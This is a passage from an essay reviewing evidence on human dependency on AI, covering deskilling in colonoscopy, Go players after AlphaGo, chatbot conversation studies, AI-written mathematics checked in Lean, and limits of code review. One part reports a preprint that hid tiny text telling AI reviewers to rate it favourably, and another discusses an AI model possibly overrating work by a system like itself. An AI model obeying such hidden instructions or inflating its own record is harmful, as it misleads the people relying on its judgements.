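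*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,443 colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres that had introduced AI software at the end of 2021. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 procedures in roughly the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 procedures in the three months after. The drop was 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from 1.6 to 10.5. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

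The fall from 28.4% to 22.4% is a non-randomised comparison between two periods, and the patients or working conditions may have differed between them. The four centres were taking part in a randomised trial, but the randomisation applied only in the second period, once the centres had the software. The date of a procedure then determined whether the software was switched on, which allows a fair comparison between procedures with and without AI in that period.

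On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, so the centres had room for other patients and took them from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 procedures in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. The later patients in the unassisted group were slightly younger, which tends to lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which tends to raise it. The drop in detection remained when Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they adjusted for age only by dividing patients into those under 60 and those 60 or over, and the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for more than a third of patients. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation to the list of possible causes. The drop was also largest at the two centres that had started with the highest rates. Budzyń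 and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, where a few unusually good months are followed by more ordinary ones.

The procedures with AI offer a partial check. In the second period, doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 patients. This is also lower than the 28.4% they had found without it a few months earlier, though the difference could be due to chance. An earlier trial found that this software raises detection by about 20% in relative terms. If the later patients simply had fewer adenomas, so that doctors with undiminished skill would have found them in 21% of patients without AI, the software should have raised this to about 25%. The actual rates, 22.4% without AI and 25.3% with it, are close to these figures.

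Budzyń and colleagues interpret the same figures differently, and the data fit both interpretations. They suspect earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI, because doctors in those trials also used it on some days and may have done worse than usual on days without it.

If AI did cause the drop, three months was probably too short for the doctors to lose skills they had built up over an average of 27.6 years. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the software become less motivated and less focused when it is off. They cite an eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues in which people's eyes moved around the image less when the software was on. Doctors who have learned to wait for the software's marker might keep waiting for it when the software is off.

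In a letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe a more benign possibility, which they call *skill reallocation*. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and attend to other parts, such as making sure the camera sees the whole bowel wall. Van de Sande and colleagues think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals don't preserve the skills doctors need when the tool fails. The study gives little sign of what the doctors might have gained in exchange, since it didn't record how long they spent inspecting the bowel. The doctors found as many advanced adenomas per procedure as before, so it is uncertain how much the drop harmed patients. Replying to the letters, Budzyń and two co-authors called their study hypothesis-generating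 and asked for rigorous trials.

A Norwegian trial has since tested doctors after the software was removed altogether. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, always in the same order. They counted procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, because this measure doesn't require a laboratory to examine the tissue.

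| Procedures with a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either group between the first and last phases, so the doctors seem neither to have lost skill nor to have learned much from the AI.

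This is reassuring, but it doesn't refute the Polish result. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors extends to a fall of roughly 5 percentage points, almost as large as the drop in Poland. Three of the seven less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. The experienced doctors also gained nothing from the software while it was on, so they may never have begun to rely on it.

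The two studies also differ in that the Polish doctors were switching between days with AI and days without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may fade once the software is gone. If so, the Polish doctors had picked up a habit they could drop, and a clinic that lost its AI would perform worse for a few weeks or months but would not need to retrain its staff.

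*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a 2025 commentary, describes a longer study by Okumura and colleagues. They followed doctors at a single centre for three years, using more than 4,700 matched cases, and found no decline in procedures without AI. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas to begin with got better, even without the software, and the others stayed the same. But the research team included developers of the software, and over three years doctors may improve for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. (The commentary also says that the Polish decline was worst among less experienced doctors, but there were none in that study.)

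### Go players after AlphaGo

The clearest evidence that people can improve at a skill by using an AI that is better at it comes from the board game Go. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol. Programs that play better than any human soon became available to everyone.

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. The study used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to estimate how much each move affected the player's chance of winning, compared with the best move available. The quality of play barely changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017.

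Players also left well-known opening sequences earlier than before. New moves had averaged 0.61 points below familiar ones on the researchers' index of quality. Familiar moves then improved by 0.60 points and new ones by 1.11, which closed most of the gap.

Players could have achieved some of this improvement by memorising the AI's favourite moves. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that human moves have matched the program's choices much more often since 2017, and that people may be copying it. Shin and colleagues tested whether copying explained all of the improvement. When they removed the roughly 40% of moves that matched the AI's choice, the remaining moves still showed the improvement. Moves 21 to 50 had improved too, and players can't have memorised those, because by the 21st move 99% of games have reached a sequence that never occurred in the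 earlier records. Players also responded better when an opponent had just departed from the AI's preferred line. They had apparently learned something general about what makes a move good.

The timing gives a clue to how they learned it. Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, examined 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals between January 2014 and March 2020. For each move they calculated

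gap = chance of winning after the AI's preferred move − chance of winning after the player's move,

with the AI estimating both chances. If the AI's move would give a 60% chance of winning and the player's gives 57%, the gap is 3 points. The average over the whole period was about 3.5.

For the first year and a half after AlphaGo's victory, players could see only the moves it made. From October 2017, they could run open-source programs such as Leela Zero on their own computers, try any move, and see the program's reply and the change in their chance of winning. Shin, Kim and Kim conclude that seeing the AI's moves made little difference, and that players improved once they could explore the reasons for those moves.

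Like the Polish study, both studies compare one period with another, but there is stronger evidence that AI caused the improvement. It followed decades of almost no change, and another study by Shin and colleagues had a comparison group. According to *Computers and chess masters*, Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, didn't improve significantly, while players with access did. The review also reports that younger players gained much more than older ones.

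Go professionals use AI differently from the Polish doctors. They study with it between games but aren't allowed to use it during a match. Their careers depend on how well they play alone, so they have a strong incentive to practise. They also get immediate feedback on their own ideas, because the program can show how any move affects their chances of winning. A doctor using detection software may see a marker on the screen before she has formed her own judgement, and when she and the software both miss an adenoma, she may not find out for years, if ever.

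A pharmacist could use a chatbot as Go players use their programs, by working out her own answers to yesterday's difficult prescriptions and then comparing them with the chatbot's. If the chatbot were sometimes wrong, she would benefit less than Go players do, because Go programs evaluate human moves almost perfectly. She would also have to find the time, since her employer pays her to check today's prescriptions.

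Go players depend on AI in the sense that they often can't verify its judgement of a position by any other means, and no human teacher could replace it. But if AI disappeared, they would still play better than they did in 2015. So people can depend on an AI for knowledge even as their unaided ability improves.

### Records of conversations with chatbots

AI companies have records of enough conversations to look for signs of dependency that would be too rare to find in an experiment. In the largest such study, *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma and McCain of Anthropic and two colleagues from outside the company examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude.

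The researchers looked for what they call *disempowerment potential*, the risk that a conversation leads someone to hold distorted beliefs about reality, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their own values. A chatbot might confirm a user's suspicion that her neighbours are spying on her, tell her that her partner is manipulative, or write a breakup message that she sends word for word. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had a language model read the conversations and rate each kind of risk from none to severe.

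The model rated the risk of distorted beliefs as severe in only about 1 in 1,300 conversations, of distorted value judgements in about 1 in 2,100, and of distorted actions in about 1 in 6,000. Mild cases were far more common, at roughly 1 in 50 to 1 in 70. The rates were higher in conversations about personal matters such as relationships. Even at 1 in 1,300, a service with a million conversations a day would have about 770 with a severe risk of distorted beliefs.

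People tended to rate these conversations more favourably than others, which is a concern for any company that trains its models on user approval. The share with moderate or severe potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues couldn't determine why. They measured the trend in conversations where users had left feedback, and the people who leave feedback, or what they talk about, may have changed.

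All these figures describe potential effects, because the researchers could see what the chatbot wrote but usually not whether the user believed it or what she did next. The categories also don't correspond closely to epistemic dependency. The patient who asked about verapamil and believed the answer might not appear in any of them, because a question about two tablets involves no distorted values, and researchers can't tell from a single exchange that she has stopped asking anyone else. Someone could become deeply dependent over years of conversations that each look harmless.

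Anthropic's Economic Index reports also measure how much people delegate to Claude. Between late 2024 and August 2025, the share of conversations in which users handed Claude a complete task with little further discussion rose from 27% to 39%. Models improved over the same months, so the rise is consistent with better AI leading people to delegate more. But by November 2025, conversations in which people worked through a task together with Claude were again a slight majority. These figures are weak evidence either way, because new features and new kinds of users also affect them. They also can't show whether people who delegated a task could still have done it themselves.

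### Fewer questions on Stack Overflow

The model of collective knowledge loss predicts that people who get answers from AI will contribute less to public knowledge. Stack Overflow, a website where programmers publicly ask and answer each other's questions, has become the standard example. Solutions posted there can help anyone who later has the same problem, but a programmer who uses a chatbot instead usually leaves no public solution.

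In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) estimated that activity on Stack Overflow fell by about 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release. To separate ChatGPT's effect from other trends, they compared the site with similar sites in Russia and China, where people had less access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful at the time. Experienced users posted less, as did beginners.

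The decline has continued. Users posted fewer than 4,000 questions in December 2025, according to the site's public data, compared with around 200,000 a month at its peak in 2014. Not all of this is due to AI, because the number of questions was already falling before ChatGPT. No comparison with other sites covers the whole period as carefully as the first six months.

These records show that people share less knowledge on Stack Overflow, but not whether programmers as a group know less. Some of the missing questions could have been answered from the documentation, and some discussions have moved elsewhere. *The Consequences of Generative AI for Online Knowledge Communities* (Burtch, Lee and Chen, 2024) found no similar fall in programming communities on Reddit, and suggests that people stay where they have social ties. Stack Overflow discourages small talk, so a user who only wants an answer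 has little reason to return once a chatbot can provide it.

The loss makes chatbots harder to replace. A programmer whose AI system fails can still search the site's old answers, which should be enough for a language that has hardly changed since 2020. But if her question is about a library released last year, she may find that nobody has asked it in public. She then has fewer alternatives than before, even if her own skills haven't declined.

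### What workers and students say about themselves

Researchers can learn little from usage records about what people were thinking, so others use surveys. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 319 people who used generative AI in their jobs at least once a week, and collected 936 examples of tasks they had done with it. People who were more confident that the AI could do a task reported less critical thinking about it, while people who were more confident in their own ability reported more. Many said their effort had shifted from gathering information and producing work to checking the AI's output, fitting it into their own work and overseeing the task.

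The first result resembles the case of the pharmacist who stops checking her chatbot's answers as it improves. But the researchers surveyed people only once, so they can't show that anyone's thinking declined. They also didn't measure whether people's confidence was justified. Someone who trusts AI to fix the grammar of an email without thinking hard about the result may be right to do so. People may also misremember how much they thought, or count a task as thoughtful because it felt difficult.

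Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, asked students and staff at a German university campus similar questions three times over about six months. The share who used AI every day rose from 52.4% to 95.7%. The share who followed a routine of thinking first, then searching the internet, then asking ChatGPT and then working further on the answer rose from 14.3% to 39.1%.

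Unlike the Microsoft survey, this one also included problems with known answers. The four problems ranged from calculating a simple percentage to finding the best solution under several constraints. Accuracy fell from 95.2% on the easiest problem to 47.8% on the hardest, where the share of people who believed they had the right answer was 34.6 percentage points higher than the share who did. People were also more confident that an answer was correct than that they could prove it. Hümmer and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty in solving problems with AI is shifting from finding a solution to verifying it.

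Their data can't establish such a shift. Only 21, 36 and 23 people took part in the three rounds, and some left and others joined, so a change may partly reflect who answered. In the last round, one person's answer could change a result by more than four percentage points. The researchers ran no statistical tests and had no group without AI. People get hard problems wrong more often whether or not they use AI, and they are often overconfident about them. The researchers asked the question about proof only of people who had used ChatGPT, so they couldn't tell whether people working alone would have been any surer. Hümmer and colleagues describe the study as an exploratory pilot.

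*Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how dependency develops. It covers 43 software engineering students at the University of Victoria in Canada, who worked in teams for a semester to design and build a web application. Their teachers encouraged them to use AI, especially for writing code, hoping this would leave more time for design. The researchers surveyed the students three times and held group discussions with eight of the 16 teams.

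Many students began the project keen to learn, but they were unfamiliar with the tools it required and felt that the deadlines were too short, so they turned to AI to get something working. Most denied letting it make design decisions, but their examples suggested otherwise. One student had asked it which files the system needed and what to put in them, and in a project like this the answers determine much of the design.

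When a discussion leader asked students what they did with AI output they couldn't check, one said they would "try to keep going", another said "Cross your fingers", and four more nodded. This worked until something broke. The students then had to find errors in a program they had built but didn't understand, and the quickest option was to ask the AI again. It would suggest a change, the change would produce a new error, and one student could no longer tell whether each step led closer to the goal or further away. Each round added code they couldn't follow, so they needed the AI more.

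Cassee and colleagues think feelings kept the cycle going. Students described being ashamed of how much they relied on AI, frustrated when it misled them, and detached from work that no longer felt like theirs. Someone who has stopped caring about a program has little reason to learn how it works. The mathematical models leave out these feelings. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, a person delegates more because the AI does better work than she does, whereas some of these students delegated more even as the AI's work was causing them problems.

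But some students already knew the tools and kept control throughout, and others realised partway through that they didn't know enough, learned more and began to overrule the AI. The second half of the project allowed three weeks for implementation instead of two, and it followed a lecture and a lab on working with AI. Students said both the extra time and the teaching helped. However, the course had no comparison group, and by then the students also had months of experience.

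Accounts like these can show how a process might work from the inside, which detection rates and counts of questions can't, but they don't show how common it is. Cassee and colleagues didn't count how many students went through the cycle, and they didn't test what the students could do without AI. Their method relies on one researcher's interpretation of what people said. They also excluded some teams from the discussions because of conflicts or members who hadn't contributed, and students in those teams may have used AI differently.

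The surveys in the same course also included fixed-scale questions, such as whether AI had helped students learn about software architecture. The cycle did not show up in those answers, and the researchers found it only when students described their work in their own words. A larger survey that relied on rating scales could therefore miss people in the same position.

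## Cases in which people cannot check the AI's work themselves

The software students in Victoria couldn't check the code that AI wrote for them, but their teachers could have. In some fields, AI systems now produce work that even leading experts struggle to check, so a person who doubts an answer can't find out whether it's right by asking someone who knows more.

### Trust and testing in science

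Like the physicists in Hardwig's example, scientists often accept colleagues' results that they can't check. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, calls the usual justification for this the *necessary trust view*. In this view, a scientist may build on work she can't check if she has good reason to trust the person who did it, and that person can be held accountable for carelessness or fraud. Training, peer review and careful records give her such reasons. She may also rely on instruments she can't check, as long as somebody understands them and takes responsibility for them.

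Koskinen argues that many AI systems break this arrangement. She uses Paul Humphreys's idea of *essential epistemic opacity*. A process is essentially opaque to people if their own limits prevent them from knowing everything that matters about how it reaches its results. As with language models, even the developers of a large image classifier cannot fully trace how it reaches a result. Koskinen gives the example of a small, colourful patch that Tom Brown and colleagues designed in 2018. When someone placed it in a scene, image classifiers identified a toaster, and the reason is still not entirely clear. Scientists must also weigh one kind of error against another, such as missed tumours against false alarms. If a classifier's training sets that balance, there may be no person whose judgement other scientists can trust.

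She accepts that computational reliabilism, the view that a system's tested reliability justifies relying on it, describes scientists' practice well. But she objects that it leaves scientists dependent on something that can't bear responsibility.

Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, argues that scientists can rely on an opaque AI system if researchers have shown by experiment that it is reliable in the relevant context. Other people then need to trust those researchers, but nobody has to understand the system. Ortmann's example is AlphaFold2, the Google DeepMind program that made accurate prediction of protein structures possible. In CASP, a contest held regularly since 1994, teams predict protein structures that have not yet been published. Assessors compare the predictions with structures found by experiment, without knowing which team made which prediction. In the fourteenth round,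 many of AlphaFold2's predictions were almost indistinguishable from the experimental results.

Ortmann seems right that a blind test gives a biologist better grounds for using an AlphaFold2 prediction than an engineer's assurance that he understands the program. But the testers need answers that didn't come from the AI.

AI systems such as AlphaFold2 have predicted more than 200 million protein structures, but experiments have established only roughly 300,000, so most of the predictions are untested. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) argues that such predictions can still be scientific knowledge, and therefore that scientific knowledge can be strongly opaque. Anyone who relies on them assumes that the untested proteins resemble the tested ones. A biologist who needs to be sure of one structure can still try to determine it in a laboratory.

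Doctors often lack that option. *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity* argues that when an opaque system predicts whether a patient's breast cancer will return, its opacity undermines the doctor's knowledge, because the system may malfunction, she can't check its output and the stakes are high. Researchers could still test the system on a large group by checking whether the cancer returned in about 20% of the patients it gave a 20% risk. That would take years, and treatments might change in the meantime. It also wouldn't show whether 20% was the right figure for a particular woman. So Ortmann's reply applies to this system only after such a study, and only for similar patients. It helps little with one-off questions, such as whether an untried economic policy will work, because testers have no similar questions with known answers.

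### What a proof checker settles

A new theorem has no known answer to compare it with, but mathematicians can check its proof. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 families of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, and most results took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing time. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematical arguments.

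To use Lean, someone first writes the definitions and the theorem in its language. A person or an AI then writes the proof as code, usually in much more detail than a human reader would want. Lean checks that each step follows from the axioms of mathematics or from something already proved, and rejects the proof if any step doesn't. The reader must also confirm that the author hasn't added a convenient new axiom or used the keyword "sorry", which tells Lean to accept a gap. If the proof passes these checks, the formal theorem follows from the axioms. Nobody has to understand or trust the AI, and the checker can be far less capable at mathematics than the AI that wrote the proof.

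Lean guarantees only that the formal statement follows from its assumptions, so people must still judge whether that statement matches what they meant. In Lean, for example, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0. The rule *a* − *b* + *b* = *a*, which holds in ordinary arithmetic, therefore fails when *a* is 2 and *b* is 3, because the left side equals 3. A mathematician who forgets this can write a statement that looks right but means something else. An accidental contradiction among the assumptions is worse, because any conclusion follows from it and Lean will correctly accept the proof.

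Careful people often make such mistakes. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) reports on 50 theorems that researchers translated into Lean by hand. After reviewing the translations, the researchers had two AI models search for errors, and confirmed mistakes in 11 of the 50. In seven other cases, the original paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. By early October 2026, contributors to FormalConjectures, a larger collection of 3,604 statements, had merged 511 fixes for translation errors.

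A Lean proof may also differ from the argument in the paper it accompanies. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a faulty argument that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The argument factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong because at *x* = 0 it gives −1 instead of 1. When they asked the model to write this argument in Lean, it used the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and Lean accepted the result. Someone who heard only that Lean had accepted the proof might think the original argument was sound.

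Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch between the written proof and the Lean code for OpenAI's best-known result. In September 2026, the company announced a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. One estimate in the written paper needs four more derivatives of a function than it controls, while the closest Lean version needs five and reaches its weaker conclusion by a different method. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Mathematicians can therefore have good reason to believe the theorem even though the paper meant to explain it remains unchecked.

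Bastounis and colleagues also prove that faithful translation into Lean is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve. This rules out a method that works for every text, but in practice people can still compare a particular paper with its Lean code. GPT-6 Astra itself explained the difference between four and five derivatives after the researchers pointed it to the right passage.

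Lean can't check whether a result is new or worth having. In October 2025, OpenAI's Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems, replied that "open" there meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions that other people had already published. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked through 30 of the 2026 manuscripts and found only seven relevant.

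### The manuscripts without formal proofs

OpenAI published 700 mathematical works produced by AI. By late November, about 42% of the main results had a proof in Lean, which a computer can check, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Readers have to check the rest by following the written argument. OpenAI warned from the start that some of the results might contain errors.

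Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the three within a day because one contained a sign error and the other two used a construction that depended on the error. Lean would have rejected the faulty step. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, in some cases to repair a proof. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit by OpenAI with finding the problems, while Infobae credits outside experts and says some later corrections addressed flaws that had invalidated a paper's conclusions. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the manuscripts to be right or fixable, but thinks some proofs contain errors that may be serious.

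*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OSVerify, an AI tool for checking proofs, found a nontrivial mistake in each of 11 OpenAI preprints on central problems, including the four-dimensional Kakeya conjecture. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, though the main conclusions still held after revision. Eleven prominent papers can't establish an error rate for hundreds of others, but they suggest that a conclusion can be right while the published argument for it is wrong. A reader who only wants to use the theorem may never notice the error.

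If few people have read a manuscript closely, the fact that no one has refuted it yet is weak evidence that it is correct. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that one mathematician told a colleague the paper on one of his favourite problems was so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. A paper that is so hard to understand is hard to refute as well as to confirm. Earlier in 2026, experts had needed time to assess just ten attempted proofs from OpenAI in a challenge called First Proof. They judged at least five likely to be correct but rejected one in which the company had been confident, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*.

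Other researchers are already using the results. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) searched 38 of the families for new lemmas and methods, leaving their validity for later study. Xie records which results have Lean proofs and what each result depends on. These records let a reader trace the effects of an error, such as a wrong sign, that could otherwise spread well beyond three manuscripts.

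Mathematicians are still some way from dependency by the three tests in the first section. They can check the formal results with some effort, and could continue their work if OpenAI withdrew its model. Replacing the model is harder, because only OpenAI can run it. OpenAI's independent advisory group warned that such private models could create a two-tier system in which AI companies leave other mathematicians behind, according to *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’* in The Indian Express.

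### Code that arrives faster than people can read it

Programmers can check a program by running it, much as researchers checked AlphaFold2's predictions with blind tests. But tests cover only the cases that somebody thought to include, so on important projects a second person often reads new code before the team accepts it. An AI system can produce code much faster than anyone can read it carefully.

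As an invented example, suppose an AI writes 10,000 lines of code a day and makes one error per 1,000 lines. The reviewer can read 2,000 lines a day and catches 80% of the errors in them. Of the ten errors made each day, she catches 1.6 on average and 8.4 get through. A new model then makes half as many errors per line but writes 50,000 lines a day. It makes 25 errors a day, of which she catches 0.8 on average and 24.2 get through. She now reads 4% of the code instead of 20%, even though she works as hard as before and may find every check worthwhile. This differs from the checking model, where the pharmacist stopped checking because it was no longer worth the effort.

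A software team whose reviewer cannot read all the code an AI writes could accept less code, or have the reviewer read only the parts where an error would do the most harm. It could also rely more on automatic tests, but these are a less independent check if the AI writes them too. For example, an AI writing dosing software for a clinic might assume that the records are in milligrams when they are in micrograms. If it makes the same assumption in the tests, the program will pass them. Programmers can use the proof assistant Lean to prove that a program meets a specification, but a person still has to judge whether the specification is right, just as with the statement of a theorem.

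All of these remedies need people who can find faults in code they didn't write. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the programmers who had used AI fell furthest behind on questions that tested this skill. They were learning an unfamiliar library, so the result is weak evidence about whether experienced reviewers lose the skill. It gives more reason to worry that new programmers may not learn it well enough to replace those reviewers.

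### AI systems that judge other AI systems

If people can't read everything, another AI might read it for them. Results in mathematics are partly encouraging. AI tools found mistakes that people had missed in the Annals translations and OpenAI's preprints, though experts confirmed these findings in both cases. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes a proof that GPT-6 Pro drafted and the coding agent Codex reviewed before OSVerify caught a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then found another error that broke it. A mathematician who counted the three clean reviews as independent would have been much too confident, for the reason Goldman gave about the guru's followers.

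Tricks that wouldn't affect a person can also work on AI reviewers. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a preprint with a hidden instruction to AI reviewers to judge it favourably. The text was tiny and matched the colour of the graph it was in. Nick Brown, an investigator, found it because he was looking for such prompts. The publisher has retracted the published paper.

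Consulting a second AI system doesn't help people who can't follow the work if it disagrees with the first. According to Information Age, a mathematician asked a version of ChatGPT about one of OpenAI's high-profile results, and it called the result a serious hallucination. A layperson couldn't tell whether the manuscript or the chatbot was right.

Anthropic has used AI to judge the progress of AI research. In September 2026, it reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. The company noted that its own models had made the ratings behind these figures. A model might overrate the contribution of a system much like itself, or accept Claude's own record of the work.

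A constant bias of this kind can't explain the increase. Every task wrongly credited to Claude raises its figure, and the figure for February was below 1%, so the rater can't have made that mistake on much more than 1% of the tasks that people led. With the same error rate in August, Claude's true share by the rater's standard would still be at least about 25%. But the error rate may have risen, since there may have been few tasks in February in which it was hard to say who was leading, and many by August. Researchers could check this by rating a random sample themselves before seeing the model's ratings. They can do this as long as they know the work well enough to recognise who made the important decisions, which becomes harder as they hand over more of it.

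### Whether loss of judgement perpetuates itself

In *AI Epistemic Risks*, Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026) describe three ways AI could weaken people's shared ability to form accurate beliefs: by persuading and manipulating them, by encouraging them to offload their thinking, and by narrowing the range of ideas that people and AI systems learn from. They expect these effects to amplify one another, and urge people to act before institutions lose the capacity to respond. This implies that a loss of judgement could perpetuate itself, because people with worse judgement may be less likely to notice the loss and less able to govern the systems that caused it.

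In software, the cycle that some of the students in Victoria fell into gives this idea some support. A company that hired only people caught in that cycle would struggle to tell whether its AI reviewer was any good. The AI ratings of research could cause the same problem, though there is no evidence yet that they have. The Turkish students also overestimated how much they had learned.

So far, the opposite has happened in mathematics. The October release made many mathematicians more vigilant, and OpenAI changed its practice within weeks. When it announced a disproof of an important conjecture about computation later that month, three outside specialists agreed to coordinate the checking, including two who had helped to formulate the conjecture in 1999, according to Inc. Russia. The change was uneven, since Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI withheld a 1,147-page physics proof while a committee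 of five physicists decided what to do with it. AlphaFold2 is also evidence against the idea, because its success hasn't stopped laboratories from determining structures by experiment.

But the mathematicians who objected had learned their subject before AI could do research in it. Their response shows that people with good judgement can notice a problem, which is compatible with Yang and colleagues' warning. A better test would give the same flawed proofs to them and to mathematicians who trained with these systems from the start, and ask both groups how sure they were of their verdicts. In the Turkish experiment, researchers discovered what the students had missed because they could set and mark an exam without relying on the students' impressions. A profession can discover its own loss of skill in the same way, as long as some of its members can still recognise a flawed proof without AI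 help.

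## Trials of ways to help people without making them more dependent

Developers and teachers have tried many ways to preserve people's ability to recognise errors for themselves, from explanations beside each answer to lessons on how chatbots go wrong. Such aids may improve people's results with the AI but leave them just as dependent on it. An aid reduces dependency only if it makes people better at doing the task without the AI or at catching the AI's mistakes.

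An aid can help people catch an AI's errors without teaching them the subject, or teach them the subject without helping them catch errors. A warning beside doubtful answers might help a pharmacist catch errors but teach her no pharmacology. A pharmacology course might teach her a great deal, yet she could still accept the chatbot's answers without reading them closely. Researchers can count the errors people catch in a single session, but they need a further test without the AI to measure what people have learned, which many trials omit.

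### Explanations

If a chatbot gives a reason why two drugs are safe together, the patient can compare it with what she already knows. But the explanation might also just reassure her.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation. They gave 27 master's students up to 16 visual puzzles, each a grid of shapes with one panel missing. The students first answered alone, then could change their answer after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a short text or a heatmap showing which parts of the picture most affected the AI's choice.

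| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The students became more accurate when they saw the AI's answer, but their confidence rose only when they saw the explanation, which didn't improve their accuracy. When the AI was wrong, they were right about 34% of the time both before and after they saw the explanation, so the explanation didn't help them catch errors. With only 27 people, though, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

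The same researchers got the opposite result with problems in words. They gave 80 students ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, and chose questions on which ChatGPT-5 was right six times and wrong four times. Each student saw the AI's answer in one of four forms:

| | Answer only | With the AI's explanation | With an expert's explanation | With probabilities |
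|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct overall | 48.5% | 72.5% | 55.5% | 47.0% |
| Accepted the AI's right answers | 62.5% | 89.2% | 68.3% | 55.0% |
| Corrected the AI's wrong answers | 27.5% | 47.5% | 36.2% | 35.0% |

Students who read the AI's explanations accepted more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. They were the only group to beat the AI's score of 60%, though they still missed more than half of its errors.

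Cohen and colleagues suggest that an explanation in words suits a problem in words, because the reader can follow the argument and see where it fails. With the puzzles, the reader has to turn the words back into shapes. The experiments also used different AI models and different kinds of explanation, so this may not be the whole reason. But their suggestion fits five earlier studies with 731 participants, cited in a review by *AI Watchdog* (2026), in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem.

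The pharmacist example shows why the effort of checking matters. She stopped checking because each check took 2 units of effort and prevented only 1.6 units of harm on average. If an explanation cut the effort to 1 unit, checking would be worthwhile again. She would catch 16 of the 20 errors in 1,000 answers, and the total of effort and harm would fall from 2,000 units to 1,400. But if the explanation also made wrong answers more convincing, so that she caught only 40% of them, each check would prevent just 0.8 units of harm on average and she would still skip it.

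### Making people think first

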